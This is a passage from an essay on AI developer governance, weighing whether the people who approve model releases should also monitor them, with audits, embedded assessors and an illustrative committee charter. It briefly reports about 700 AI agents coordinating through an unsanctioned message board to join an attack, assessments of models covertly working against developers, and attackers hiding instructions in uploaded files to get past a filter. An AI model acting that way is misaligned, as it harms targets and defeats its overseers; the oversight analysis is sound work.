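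These precedents make a stronger case for taking monitoring away from Alder's head of product, who has sales to protect, than from the head of safety, who also voted for release but may gain less from it. The FDA is a closer example of separating approvers from monitors, but its safety office was too weak to test the idea well.

Many regulators, including nuclear ones, handle licensing and inspection in separate offices of the same agency. In 1974 Congress split the US Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating it, but the new regulator kept both licensing and inspection. A single agency can quickly pass inspectors' findings to the officials who handle licences, but its leaders may listen more to the licensing office, as the FDA's safety staff felt their leaders did.

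None of the four cases compares similar products under combined and separate arrangements, so they can't show how many accidents separation prevents. A separate office might also have accepted the FAA's assumption about pilots, and the ethics committees' shortage of time would have hurt any group with the same workload. The cases are more useful for showing what monitors need, such as data, staff and someone senior who has to listen.

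### What an AI developer can copy

A developer can adopt some of these features without a law requiring them. It can give monitors direct access to data, let them report to somebody who doesn't run launches, and have an independent person confirm a model's risk rating. It can also run meetings the way DMCs do. The sponsor's staff can attend an open session to explain the trial and answer questions, but they leave before the committee discusses the comparative results. Alder's approvers could likewise tell the monitors about the tester who wanted two more weeks, then leave them to decide what the new data meant.

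The FDA warns that defining independence too strictly can exclude the researchers who know most about a treatment from monitoring committees. AI developers would probably find it harder than drug companies do to recruit members who are both independent and expert, because so many experts on advanced models work for the developers or own shares in them. Medicine has far more qualified people to choose from, yet the HHS Office of Inspector General found that NIH has trouble recruiting and training committee members.

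A company's committee can't have a regulator's legal powers. The FDA and the FAA can give orders to a manufacturer, and the manufacturer can't dismiss the officials who issue them. A developer's committee normally has only the powers the company gives it, and the company may be able to take them away. OpenAI's SSC is a partial exception, because of the conditions the state attorneys general set.

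Drug sponsors and banks are better comparisons for AI developers than regulators are, because they also face commercial pressure. The FAA may want to help American manufacturers, but it doesn't sell aircraft. A drug company loses money when a trial stops, and an AI developer loses customers when it withdraws a model. The comparison with banks is limited, though, because a bank bears much of the loss from a bad loan, while an AI developer's models mostly endanger other people. A bank's owners therefore have a stronger reason to want honest monitoring.

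Trial monitors also have a control group, which a developer usually lacks. If reports of cyberattacks rise after Alder's launch, nobody can easily tell how many of the attacks would have happened anyway. The developer could get a partial comparison by giving a new tool to half its customers at first and comparing misuse between the two groups. But attackers could keep opening new accounts until one had the tool, and some harms are too serious to risk for an experiment.

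Medical committees also meet less often than Alder's monitors would need to. In the NIH trials, 87 percent of the committees met only once or twice a year. The FDA notes that such meetings may be impractical even in a short trial, and suggests pausing before researchers raise the dose or using an independent individual who can act faster to monitor the trial. Alder's filter began to fail within 40 days of launch, so its monitors would have to work every day and have permission to restrict the model before any committee could meet.

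## Can internal audit or outside assessors check the committee, and do any rules require it?

Internal auditors could check a safety committee if they report to the board and can read the committee's records. Outside assessors could too, but the four that OpenAI invited in November 2026 are mainly examining its models and tests, not the people who approve releases. Anthropic has given one outside team wider access. Laws and voluntary codes mostly call for disclosure or some kind of audit, and generally let the same people approve a release and monitor it afterwards.

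### The three lines model

Many companies divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model. Schuett describes the first line as the staff who supply products to customers and are ultimately responsible for managing the risks. The second line consists of specialists in areas such as security and compliance, who help the first line but also monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which takes no direct part in core operations and gives the board an independent opinion on whether the rest of the system works. Outside auditors and regulators are more independent than internal audit.

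Companies use the model to keep several risk teams from duplicating one another's work or leaving gaps between them. It has critics, but most listed companies have adopted it, and it is especially common in finance. Schuett also cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. The link may exist because well-run companies are more willing to pay for good auditors, and none of these outcomes is much like withdrawing a dangerous AI model.

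The committee that approved Alder, the invented model with the leaking filter, doesn't fit neatly into any one line. The heads of research and product take the risk, because their staff build and sell the model. The heads of safety, security and law would normally challenge them. But when all five vote for a launch, the last three share responsibility for a business decision, and when they read the analyst's warning on day 40, they are monitoring the result of a decision they helped make.

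Under the three lines model, risk specialists may advise and monitor at the same time, and business managers are expected to watch the risks they take. But the five managers may not also assure the board that they approved and monitored Alder properly, because the directors would then have no independent opinion to compare with the committee's own. The model therefore strongly supports having a separate auditor, but gives little reason to take monitoring away from the people who approve deployments.

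OpenAI's SAG mostly challenges decisions, since it advises and leadership decides. But it also oversees compliance with a framework under which it makes recommendations, which comes close to auditing itself. Anthropic's RSO both challenges decisions and helps make them. OpenAI's SSC is part of the board to which an auditor would report. Because the SSC can also halt a launch, an auditor should be free to examine how it handled its briefings and report the findings to other directors.

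An auditor can lose her independence by helping to make the decisions she audits. Suppose Alder's committee invites the company's head of internal audit to its launch meeting and asks her to sign the approval. If she signs, she can no longer audit the decision. She could attend the meeting, request documents and point out missing evidence, as long as other people vote. For the same reason, she shouldn't be the person who restricts Alder on day 40, so the company needs someone else with the power to do that.

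### What an internal auditor would add

Schuett argues that internal auditors, besides keeping the board informed, could find risk practices that don't work. In Alder's case, the auditor would start with the minutes, where she would see that the committee had turned down a tester's request for two more weeks. She would check whether it had recorded its reasons. She would also find that nobody had sent the committee the changes made on days 12 and 25, and she would trace why the analyst's warning took four days to reach someone who could act.

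The directors would learn from her report that the company had no working rule for deciding which changes needed a new approval. The committee might not notice this fault, or might prefer not to mention it. The report wouldn't establish whether Alder was safe.

Schuett also suggests that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers. An analyst who thought the committee was ignoring her could then reach the board without going through the people who had approved the model.

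Schuett acknowledges that audits add friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. Capture seems the most serious of these problems for a committee that includes powerful executives. If the chief executive sets the auditor's pay and budget, reporting to the board won't protect the auditor much. It would help if only the directors could appoint, pay or dismiss the auditor.

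Even a capable and independent auditor sees only part of the record. Suppose Alder's committee mishandles one warning in ten, and the auditor reads 20 warnings chosen at random. She has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. If the committee mishandles only one in 50, her chance falls to 33 percent. A small sample can therefore reveal a common fault but may miss a rare one. Because a single mishandled warning about a dangerous model could matter a great deal, she should read every warning about severe harm and sample the rest.

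AI developers have little experience with internal audit. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies in December 2025, and seven got zero on whether they involve internal audit.

### Auditing models, systems and governance

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) makes a more detailed proposal. It divides possible audits into three levels and judges how expensive each would be, how much it would slow releases and how quickly its findings would go out of date. The table applies these levels to Alder.

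| Level | What the auditor examines | What she might check for Alder | Cost and friction | How fast findings go stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities and the reliability of safeguards | Whether the filter works in languages other than English | High | Fast |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | Whether the logs capture what the day-25 tool does while unattended | Medium | At a medium pace |
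| Governance | Board oversight, safety committees, release decisions and overrides | Who could restrict Alder, and whether the analyst knew | Low | Slowly |

Only an audit at the governance level would directly examine whether a committee approved and monitored a model properly. It is also the cheapest, because experienced auditors already know how to check who has authority and whether they use it. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has tested them at an AI developer. The ratings may overstate how long an audit's findings would stay valid. OpenAI changed its rules for stopping and reviewing models several times between August and November 2026, so an audit completed in July would have been out of date by November.

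Good governance records can also hide a technical failure. Alder's committee could have kept perfect minutes of a decision based on tests in only one language, and an auditor who read only the minutes would have approved of the process. Gomez and colleagues consider a combination of all three levels the most expensive option but also the most resilient, because work at one level can catch what another misses.

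Developers make a major release roughly every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues, so an annual audit would happen about once every three releases. If the audit fell at a random point in the year, the average wait after a problem like Alder's would be six months, and the company might have launched one or two more models by then. Quarterly audits would cut the average wait to about six weeks. But more frequent audits take more of the safety staff's time, so a developer could instead review governance once a year and order a quick extra review whenever a safeguard fails.

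Gomez and colleagues favour employing a chief auditor who can bring in outside specialists. Employees can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, and outsiders add skills and some independence from management. The chief auditor proposes an audit plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board approves it. The plan shouldn't need the safety committee's agreement, because the committee could then steer the auditor away from its own decisions.

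Access determines how much the auditor can learn. An organisation chart would show her who was supposed to receive the warning about Alder. She would need interviews and incident records to learn who received it, and system logs to check those accounts.

### Outside assessors before November 2026

Developers have used outside assessors much more than internal auditors. In a November 2025 post, OpenAI said that outside assessors provide "additional protections against self-confirmation", a problem close to self-review. But OpenAI had considerable control over what the public learned from them. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it included assessors' findings in its own safety documents "where possible and relevant", which left the company to judge what was relevant.

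METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the resulting post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it. Readers couldn't tell whether the team had changed anything important, and a company that is about to sell a model has an interest in how an assessment of it reads.

Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the July attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI. They initially had only two days on site, and two further invitations brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the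 agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

The investigators still produced useful findings in that time. In its August report, METR described about 1,200 agents exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Outsiders can learn a lot from this about the agents, but much less about OpenAI's managers. In a full audit, the investigators would also have asked who decided the test environment was secure, who received the early warnings and how those people responded. Three people could hardly have reconstructed all of that as well in six days.

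Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the July incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, added that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use and how the company responds to an alarm. It proposed an embedded assessor, an outsider who works inside the developer with access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo wanted that role for itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the gap it describes is real. Someone who tested only the finished Alder would not learn that the committee had turned down two more weeks of testing.

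### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro reported that their staff would receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with engineers. The first assessments cover whether models behave as intended and safeguards work, both during training and in internal use.

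| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the access it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and selected researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its tests and monitors missed | Samples of the model at different stages, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
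| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, selected tests and results, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs | Internal models and systems, through its own software for analysing them |

The arrangements differ a lot in length and independence. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. METR can set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI selected, and METR and OpenAI have tentatively agreed on a second assessment, of monitoring. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thought its role looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work could still make OpenAI's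 models safer, but it is closer to helping the business than to auditing it.

OpenAI also controls much of the access. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the participating Transluce employees and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more material during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. These precautions are reasonable for a company with dangerous models and valuable secrets, but they also let OpenAI withhold embarrassing material from an assessor. As a partial safeguard, Transluce has agreed to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It isn't accepting payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

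Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish something based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had dismissed a warning, but OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo couldn't find the records, Apollo could tell the public about the refusal but not about the warning. The rule guards against publishing gossip as fact, but it also gives the most protection to a company that keeps poor records.

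Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company. This is a significant gap, because such a model can do harm even if OpenAI never releases it. Disputes over access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the SSC. Transluce can also raise concerns with the SSC directly, and will give it the complete, unredacted findings.

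That last term may be the most valuable part of the agreement, because directors who usually depend on managers for information will get an outsider's criticism in full. The SSC has a small conflict of its own, since Transluce might conclude that the tests were too weak to support a release that the SSC had let through. Even so, hearing such criticism would make it easier for the committee to correct its mistake.

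None of the first four assessments is mainly about whether SAG, leadership or the SSC made good decisions. thezvi objected that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's planned follow-up, which should last about eight weeks in early 2027, comes closest because it should include information on how test results inform decisions to release models. If Transluce can compare those results with the recommendations and minutes, it could begin to audit the approval process.

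### Altman's promise and OpenAI's reply

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, as Anthropic had already pledged to do. The November agreements fall short of that promise. Transluce described its access as "not comparable to" that of an employee. METR's first assessment is also narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

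Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also reported that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An analyst like Alder's might keep quiet as a result. For checking a committee, this restriction may be worse than limited access to models, because minutes rarely record doubts that people chose not to raise.

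Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar objections. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled asking colleagues why assessors were still negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised so much more. The three had seen the work firsthand, though they may resent losing their jobs. According to thezvi, OpenAI apparently fired them over information shared during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the firings were justified, they may make current employees more careful about what they tell assessors.

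OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that they can use a process to have the company confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

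The critics have the better argument about the promise. The lack of an industry standard explains why the details are unsettled, but "employee-like access" was already a fairly clear standard, and Altman chose it. But the critics' claim that the assessments can't be independent at all goes too far. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors examine. That requirement would rule out most voluntary assessments. An assessor who can publish unfavourable findings, list what the company withheld and appeal to directors still has some independence. A short first pilot could also lead to wider access.

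### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic had announced broader access for METR a month earlier. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require only limited redactions, for example of customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how it builds its models.

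Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that employees may speak to the METR team much as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks, and that Anthropic encourages this. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was redacted. METR has also agreed to keep this team's work separate from its other researchers, including those working with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, since METR also assesses Anthropic's competitors, but it means the team's colleagues at METR can't easily check its conclusions.

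The right to publish on safety practices matters most for governance. METR could examine whether the chief executive and the RSO received a serious warning before they approved a release. None of OpenAI's first four assessments is designed to do this. The exclusion for privileged information could hinder such an examination if lawyers took part in the discussion. Anthropic could reduce that problem by recording its safety reasoning separately from the legal advice.

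Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. It compares the company's arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is probably that a bank can't remove its examiners because it dislikes their findings, whereas METR works at Anthropic under a private agreement and may hope to be invited back.

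Payment can also compromise an outside assessor's independence. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Yet its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Public companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment alone doesn't make an assessment worthless. But it is a reason to let the board, rather than the executives who approve releases, choose the assessor and renew the contract.

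OpenAI's reply to its critics looks weaker beside this arrangement, because Anthropic faced the same lack of standards and still gave METR much broader access. It is too early to tell which arrangement will reveal more, because formal access doesn't guarantee that employees will speak openly or that managers will act on METR's reports.

### What laws and codes require

The rules vary in legal force and in how directly they deal with a safety committee.

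| Rule | Legal force | Main demand | Does it separate approval from monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | Assurance about how the company manages severe risks, reported to its board | No |
| California, SB 53 | Binding | Disclosure, and compliance with the company's own published framework | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Mainly disclosure | No |
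| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | An annual audit | Not through the audit alone |
| White House Accord | Voluntary and unenforceable | Internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor | No |

The European code comes closest to the three lines model because it treats assurance as a separate job. However, one executive may both assess a model's risks before launch and monitor them afterwards. Gomez and colleagues add that the developer must document who is responsible for assessing its risk processes, and that the results must reach the board or an equivalent body. The developer can still choose whether employees or outsiders do the assessment. If Alder's company chose a member of the approving committee, it would defeat the purpose of assurance.

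California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company considers its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe how the company uses outside assessors and what internal governance ensures that staff carry out the framework. A company could meet this duty by writing that the same five managers approve and monitor every model. But if it published a division of powers and didn't keep to it, the state could seek penalties. Vague frameworks therefore carry less legal risk for the company, which may be one reason so many are vague.

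SB 53 also requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. This gives the board a source of information besides the committee's summaries. A quarterly report would be too slow for the leak on day 40, but it could reveal that analysts' warnings were repeatedly ignored.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like the Californian law, it relies on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Regulators can compare the date and description in an incident report with the company's internal records, but incident reporting doesn't require anyone independent to be present when the committee makes its decisions.

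Illinois goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028 under SB 315. How well these audits check a committee will depend on what the auditors can read and how they define success. If they check only whether a company followed its published procedures, Alder's developer could pass because the committee met, voted and filed its minutes. Auditors who can also read raw warnings and interview the people who sent them could find out whether the committee took the evidence seriously, without changing who approves or monitors deployments.

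President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI already had the SSC, which state attorneys general had required it to keep, and Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, so neither company would necessarily need to move any decision to different people.

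The pledge on outsiders may also be easier to meet than a promise to hire auditors, because in Anthropic's description the companies promised to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". OpenAI presents its four assessments as supporting its commitments under the Accord. An evaluator can test a model thoroughly without asking who approved it. Alder's developer could hire one to attack the filter every month in a dozen languages without anyone outside the company having to read the committee's minutes.

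## How could a developer separate the two functions, and when should it not?

The main laws and codes let a developer decide how far to separate approval from monitoring. For a large developer whose models could cause severe harm, the best arrangement is probably two committees that report to different people, plus one person who can pause a model before either committee meets. A small developer may not have enough experts for that. Nobody appears to have compared such arrangements at AI developers, so the choice depends on evidence from other fields and on reasoning about how each arrangement would handle a case like Alder's.

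### Four designs

The smallest change is to keep one committee but require it to write down, before release, what would lead it to withdraw the model. Developers already make similar promises about launches, and withdrawal criteria extend the idea to the period after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of developers' safety frameworks. Under these commitments, a company applies certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of danger.

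Fixed criteria reduce role ambiguity but don't remove self-review or role conflict. The rewritten charter for Alder's committee would have had this effect. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that rules only move discretion elsewhere, because somebody still has to define the trigger, measure it and confirm that the model has met it.

The company can also rewrite its criteria. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes to developers' safety frameworks, records that Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk doesn't rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Some rewriting is sensible. Much of the framework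 OpenAI was revising in August dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But no committee should be able to loosen the recall criteria for a model that is already on sale.

A developer could instead keep one committee and divide its members. Five of ten members might approve Alder, and the other five would review it after launch. Nobody would judge their own vote, and each member would have only one duty towards Alder. The reviewers would still be judging close colleagues, which ACCA's code for accountants also treats as a threat. If the two halves swapped jobs for the next model, reviewers would have a reason to be lenient, because those who recalled Alder in March could have their own approval reviewed in June by the members who had approved Alder.

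That sort of trade would be less likely if the developer had two committees, with the approvers reporting to the chief executive and the monitors to the board of directors. This would remove the monitors' conflicting duty to product teams and most of the self-review, but each committee might think a problem belongs to the other. The board would also need directors who can handle the monitors' reports. Of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues scored, only OpenAI and Naver got more than 25 percent for having a board risk committee explicitly responsible for AI safety.

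A developer can separate the two functions most fully by giving monitoring to a body outside management. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes how an external board can be a separate legal entity with a contract that makes its decisions binding. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, works roughly like this. Meta funds a trust, which funds a company that contracts the members. Managers can't easily punish such monitors, so they face little pressure to please a chief executive. But a developer that ignores them faces at worst a claim for breach of contract, so it would also have to give them a technical means of cutting off access.

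Outside bodies can also collapse. Google shut down an advisory council a week after announcing it. At Axon, which makes police equipment, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations were an effective protest, but members who resign can no longer monitor the company.

The embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic are not yet monitors of this kind. Rosenbacke and colleagues observed in October 2026 that no leading developer had described who outside the company could stop anything. They want a supervisor with employee-level access, money from a fund that several developers pay into, and the power to halt a short, published list of actions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says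 evaluators should also have no other significant business with the developer and no pay that depends on their findings. Even a well-protected supervisor may hesitate to use its powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

The designs also differ in what they cost.

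| Design | Time | Expertise | Access to information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One committee with fixed recall criteria | Extra work before launch, little afterwards | No new people | Good; members already know the model |
| One committee with different members for approval and review | A handover before each review | Up to twice as many qualified members | Good; both halves use the same files |
| Two committees with different reporting lines | Slow when they disagree | Two full groups, and directors able to settle disputes | Good only if monitors can read the logs themselves |
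| A monitoring body outside management | Slow at first, while members learn how the company works | Hard to find, because many experts work for developers or own shares in them | Whatever the contract guarantees |

### A team and an overseeing board

Stix and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for models that a developer uses internally. They would create an Internal Deployment Team of employees with technical and governance expertise, and a separate Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. The team tests a new system before other staff can use it, applies safeguards and reports to the board. The board decides whether the company may use the system and, if so, writes the rules on who can use it and for what. The team switches on access only after the board has done this. It then enforces the rules and continues to test the system, and the board oversees its work.

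The company would appoint the board, preferably from independent outside experts, and could draw on an external board it already has. If a system raised national security concerns, officials from selected government agencies could make up the board instead. Officials would be harder for the company to ignore or replace. But governments depend on AI developers for some of their operations, so officials might not be neutral.

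The board could ask for more tests, audit access permissions after a near miss, and share information with government agencies. It would also have usage logs, and alarms that automatically lock out anyone who breaks the rules. Stix and colleagues suggest that it review internal use every day, which seems unrealistic for part-time outsiders. Schuett and colleagues found no external ethics board that appeared to need full-time members, and Axon's had only two official meetings a year.

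This proposal separates the people who test a system from the people who decide whether to use it, and it takes the decision away from management. It doesn't separate approval from monitoring, because the board that permits internal use also oversees it. In Alder's case, the board would have let staff use the model before launch and set limits on that use, then later had to judge any report that those limits were too loose. The team would also have been checking safeguards it had installed. A developer could reduce both problems by sending the team's monitoring reports to a second reader who had no part in the decision.

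Stix and colleagues acknowledge that an external board can make mistakes and that much depends on who can overrule or disband it. If the company appointed the board, it would presumably hold both powers unless it signed them away.

### The case for keeping them together

Combining the two functions is ordinary. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of recommended practices, describes an AI ethics committee as both approving and monitoring projects, and doesn't present the combination as unusual. The main problem it raises is that the committee may lack the expertise to review a particular case.

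OpenAI made a related argument in July 2026, when it put its safety department under Mia Glaese, its vice president for research and safety. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the merger was vital to giving safety engineers an earlier say in model development, product design and launches. People who join a project early learn things that a later reviewer will miss. But Chen's argument supports putting safety engineers close to the researchers, and a company could do that while giving somebody else the decision on a recall.

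The approvers' knowledge of the model is the strongest reason to keep them involved after launch. They can pass much of it on by briefing the monitors, handing over the test files and answering questions. Schuett and colleagues suggest liaisons, board members who attend other teams' meetings to learn how the company works. But some knowledge is hard to hand over, such as a tester's sense of which result looked odd. Approvers should therefore help diagnose and repair faults, but there is less reason to involve them in deciding whether a fault is serious enough to withdraw the model.

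A single body can also act faster in an emergency than two committees that must agree before anyone acts, but an immediate pause doesn't need a committee. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line, and nobody may punish them for it. A developer could give the same power to its monitoring lead and to every member of the approving committee. The risk of bias comes from letting approvers decide alone that their model should stay on sale or is safe to bring back, not from their being too eager to stop it.

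A single committee can't claim that a problem was another group's job. This matters most when the line between two groups would be vague. But members of one committee can still shift blame to one another, and if they hide a mistake, nobody else is looking. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each important decision to have a named owner, with a record of who challenged it and what happened next. Two committees could do this as easily as one, with one person answering for the approval and another for the response to each warning.

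A small developer has a better case for combining the functions. Two committees of seven that share two members need 12 different people, and a company with 40 employees may have only four who can judge a safeguard. Such a company could vary the separation according to each model's risk, as Nvidia does in the framework summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Nvidia's engineering teams document the results for models in the lowest risk categories, a business unit leader must approve models in the second-highest, and an independent committee must approve those in the highest. A small developer could keep one committee for harmless models and pay an outside expert to join recall decisions on dangerous ones. Being small doesn't justify doing less than that, because a small company's model can help an attacker just as much as a large company's can.

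For a model with published weights, which nobody can recall, a developer would do better to put its scarce independent experts on the approval.

### An illustrative charter

Suppose Alder's developer replaces its five-person committee before it launches its next model, Birch. All numbers in the charter and events below are illustrative, not recommended standards.

| Rule | Illustrative number |
|---|---|
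| Size of the release committee and the review committee | Seven members each |
| Members who sit on both | At most two |
| Length of an approval | 90 days |
| Weekly check on the filter | 1,000 requests that human reviewers have judged harmful |
| Recall trigger | The filter lets through more than 65 of the 1,000 |
| Pause by the monitoring lead alone | Up to 72 hours |
| Time for directors to settle a dispute | Five days |

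The release committee consists of managers and answers to the chief executive. The review committee and the monitoring lead answer to the directors, who appoint them. The directors can remove a member of the review committee only by a two-thirds vote, and never because they dislike a decision. Schuett and colleagues recommend requiring a special majority and banning removal for the substance of a member's decisions.

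Members who sit on both committees can answer questions about a model they approved, but they can't vote on restricting it. Without this rule, even two shared members could make a restriction much less likely. Suppose seven people judge a warning independently, and each has a 60 percent chance of voting to restrict the model. A majority will vote to restrict it 71 percent of the time. If two of the seven always defend the approval, the figure falls to 34 percent. If those two don't vote, the other five will restrict the model 68 percent of the time.

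The filter is allowed to let through at most 5 percent of harmful requests, but the trigger is set at 6.5 percent to allow for chance. If the true rate were exactly 5 percent, fewer than 2 percent of weekly samples would set off the trigger. At a true rate of 8 percent, about 95 percent of them would.

Every member writes down their view before the discussion begins, and the directors receive all the written views. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company that logs dissent after the decision can show that somebody heard the objection, but not that it could have changed the decision. They would also keep the names of dissenters out of the public summary, so that junior staff can object without being penalized.

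### A warning on day 20

On day 20 an analyst finds that Birch's filter has let through 72 of the week's 1,000 harmful requests. It let through 58 of the 400 requests with an attached file (14.5 percent), but only 14 of the other 600 (2.3 percent). Attackers have apparently learned to hide instructions inside documents.

The monitoring lead switches off file uploads that morning and leaves the rest of Birch running. She doesn't need anyone's permission or have to establish whether the release committee should have foreseen the trick. With Alder, the company took four days just to find out who could do this.

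Her pause ends on day 23 unless the review committee extends it. If too few members attend to vote, the pause continues until enough do. Schuett and colleagues note that strict attendance rules can bias a board towards inaction, which would restore the uploads without this exception.

### The committees disagree

By day 22, engineers have a fix. They attack it 200 times and succeed eight times, a rate of 4 percent. The release committee votes six to one to restore uploads.

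The review committee meets the next day. Its members notice that with only 200 attempts, the true rate could be between about 2 and 8 percent, and that the engineers who wrote the repair also tested it. They vote three to two to keep uploads off. Under the charter, the dispute goes to the directors, and the restriction stays in place while they consider it.

The directors read both committees' reasons and the written dissents, including one from the head of security, a member of the release committee. They ask a different team to run the repaired filter on 1,000 stored harmful requests with files attached, none of which the engineers have seen. The test puts no customer at risk. The filter lets through 34, so the true rate is probably below 5 percent. On day 28 the directors restore uploads and order daily samples for two weeks, because attackers will try something new.

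The release committee was right that the repair worked, though the evidence was thin, as the review committee said. Their disagreement was expensive. Suppose uploads earn $300,000 a day and attract 200 harmful requests a day. The first two days of the pause cost $600,000 and stopped about 58 requests that the old filter would have let through, or roughly $10,000 per request. The six days after the repair cost $1.8 million and stopped only about 41 that the repaired filter would have let through, or $44,000 per request. Nobody knew on day 22 that the repair was sound, and if one such request in a hundred led to a $5 million attack, both parts of the pause would have been worth it or nearly so. But the developer could have avoided most of the six-day delay by having an independent team ready to test repairs.

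### Renewal on day 90

If the release committee doesn't renew Birch's approval by day 90, the approval lapses and the company has to move customers back to the previous model. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI agents, which would stop on a set date unless someone renewed them, as some laws expire unless legislators extend them.

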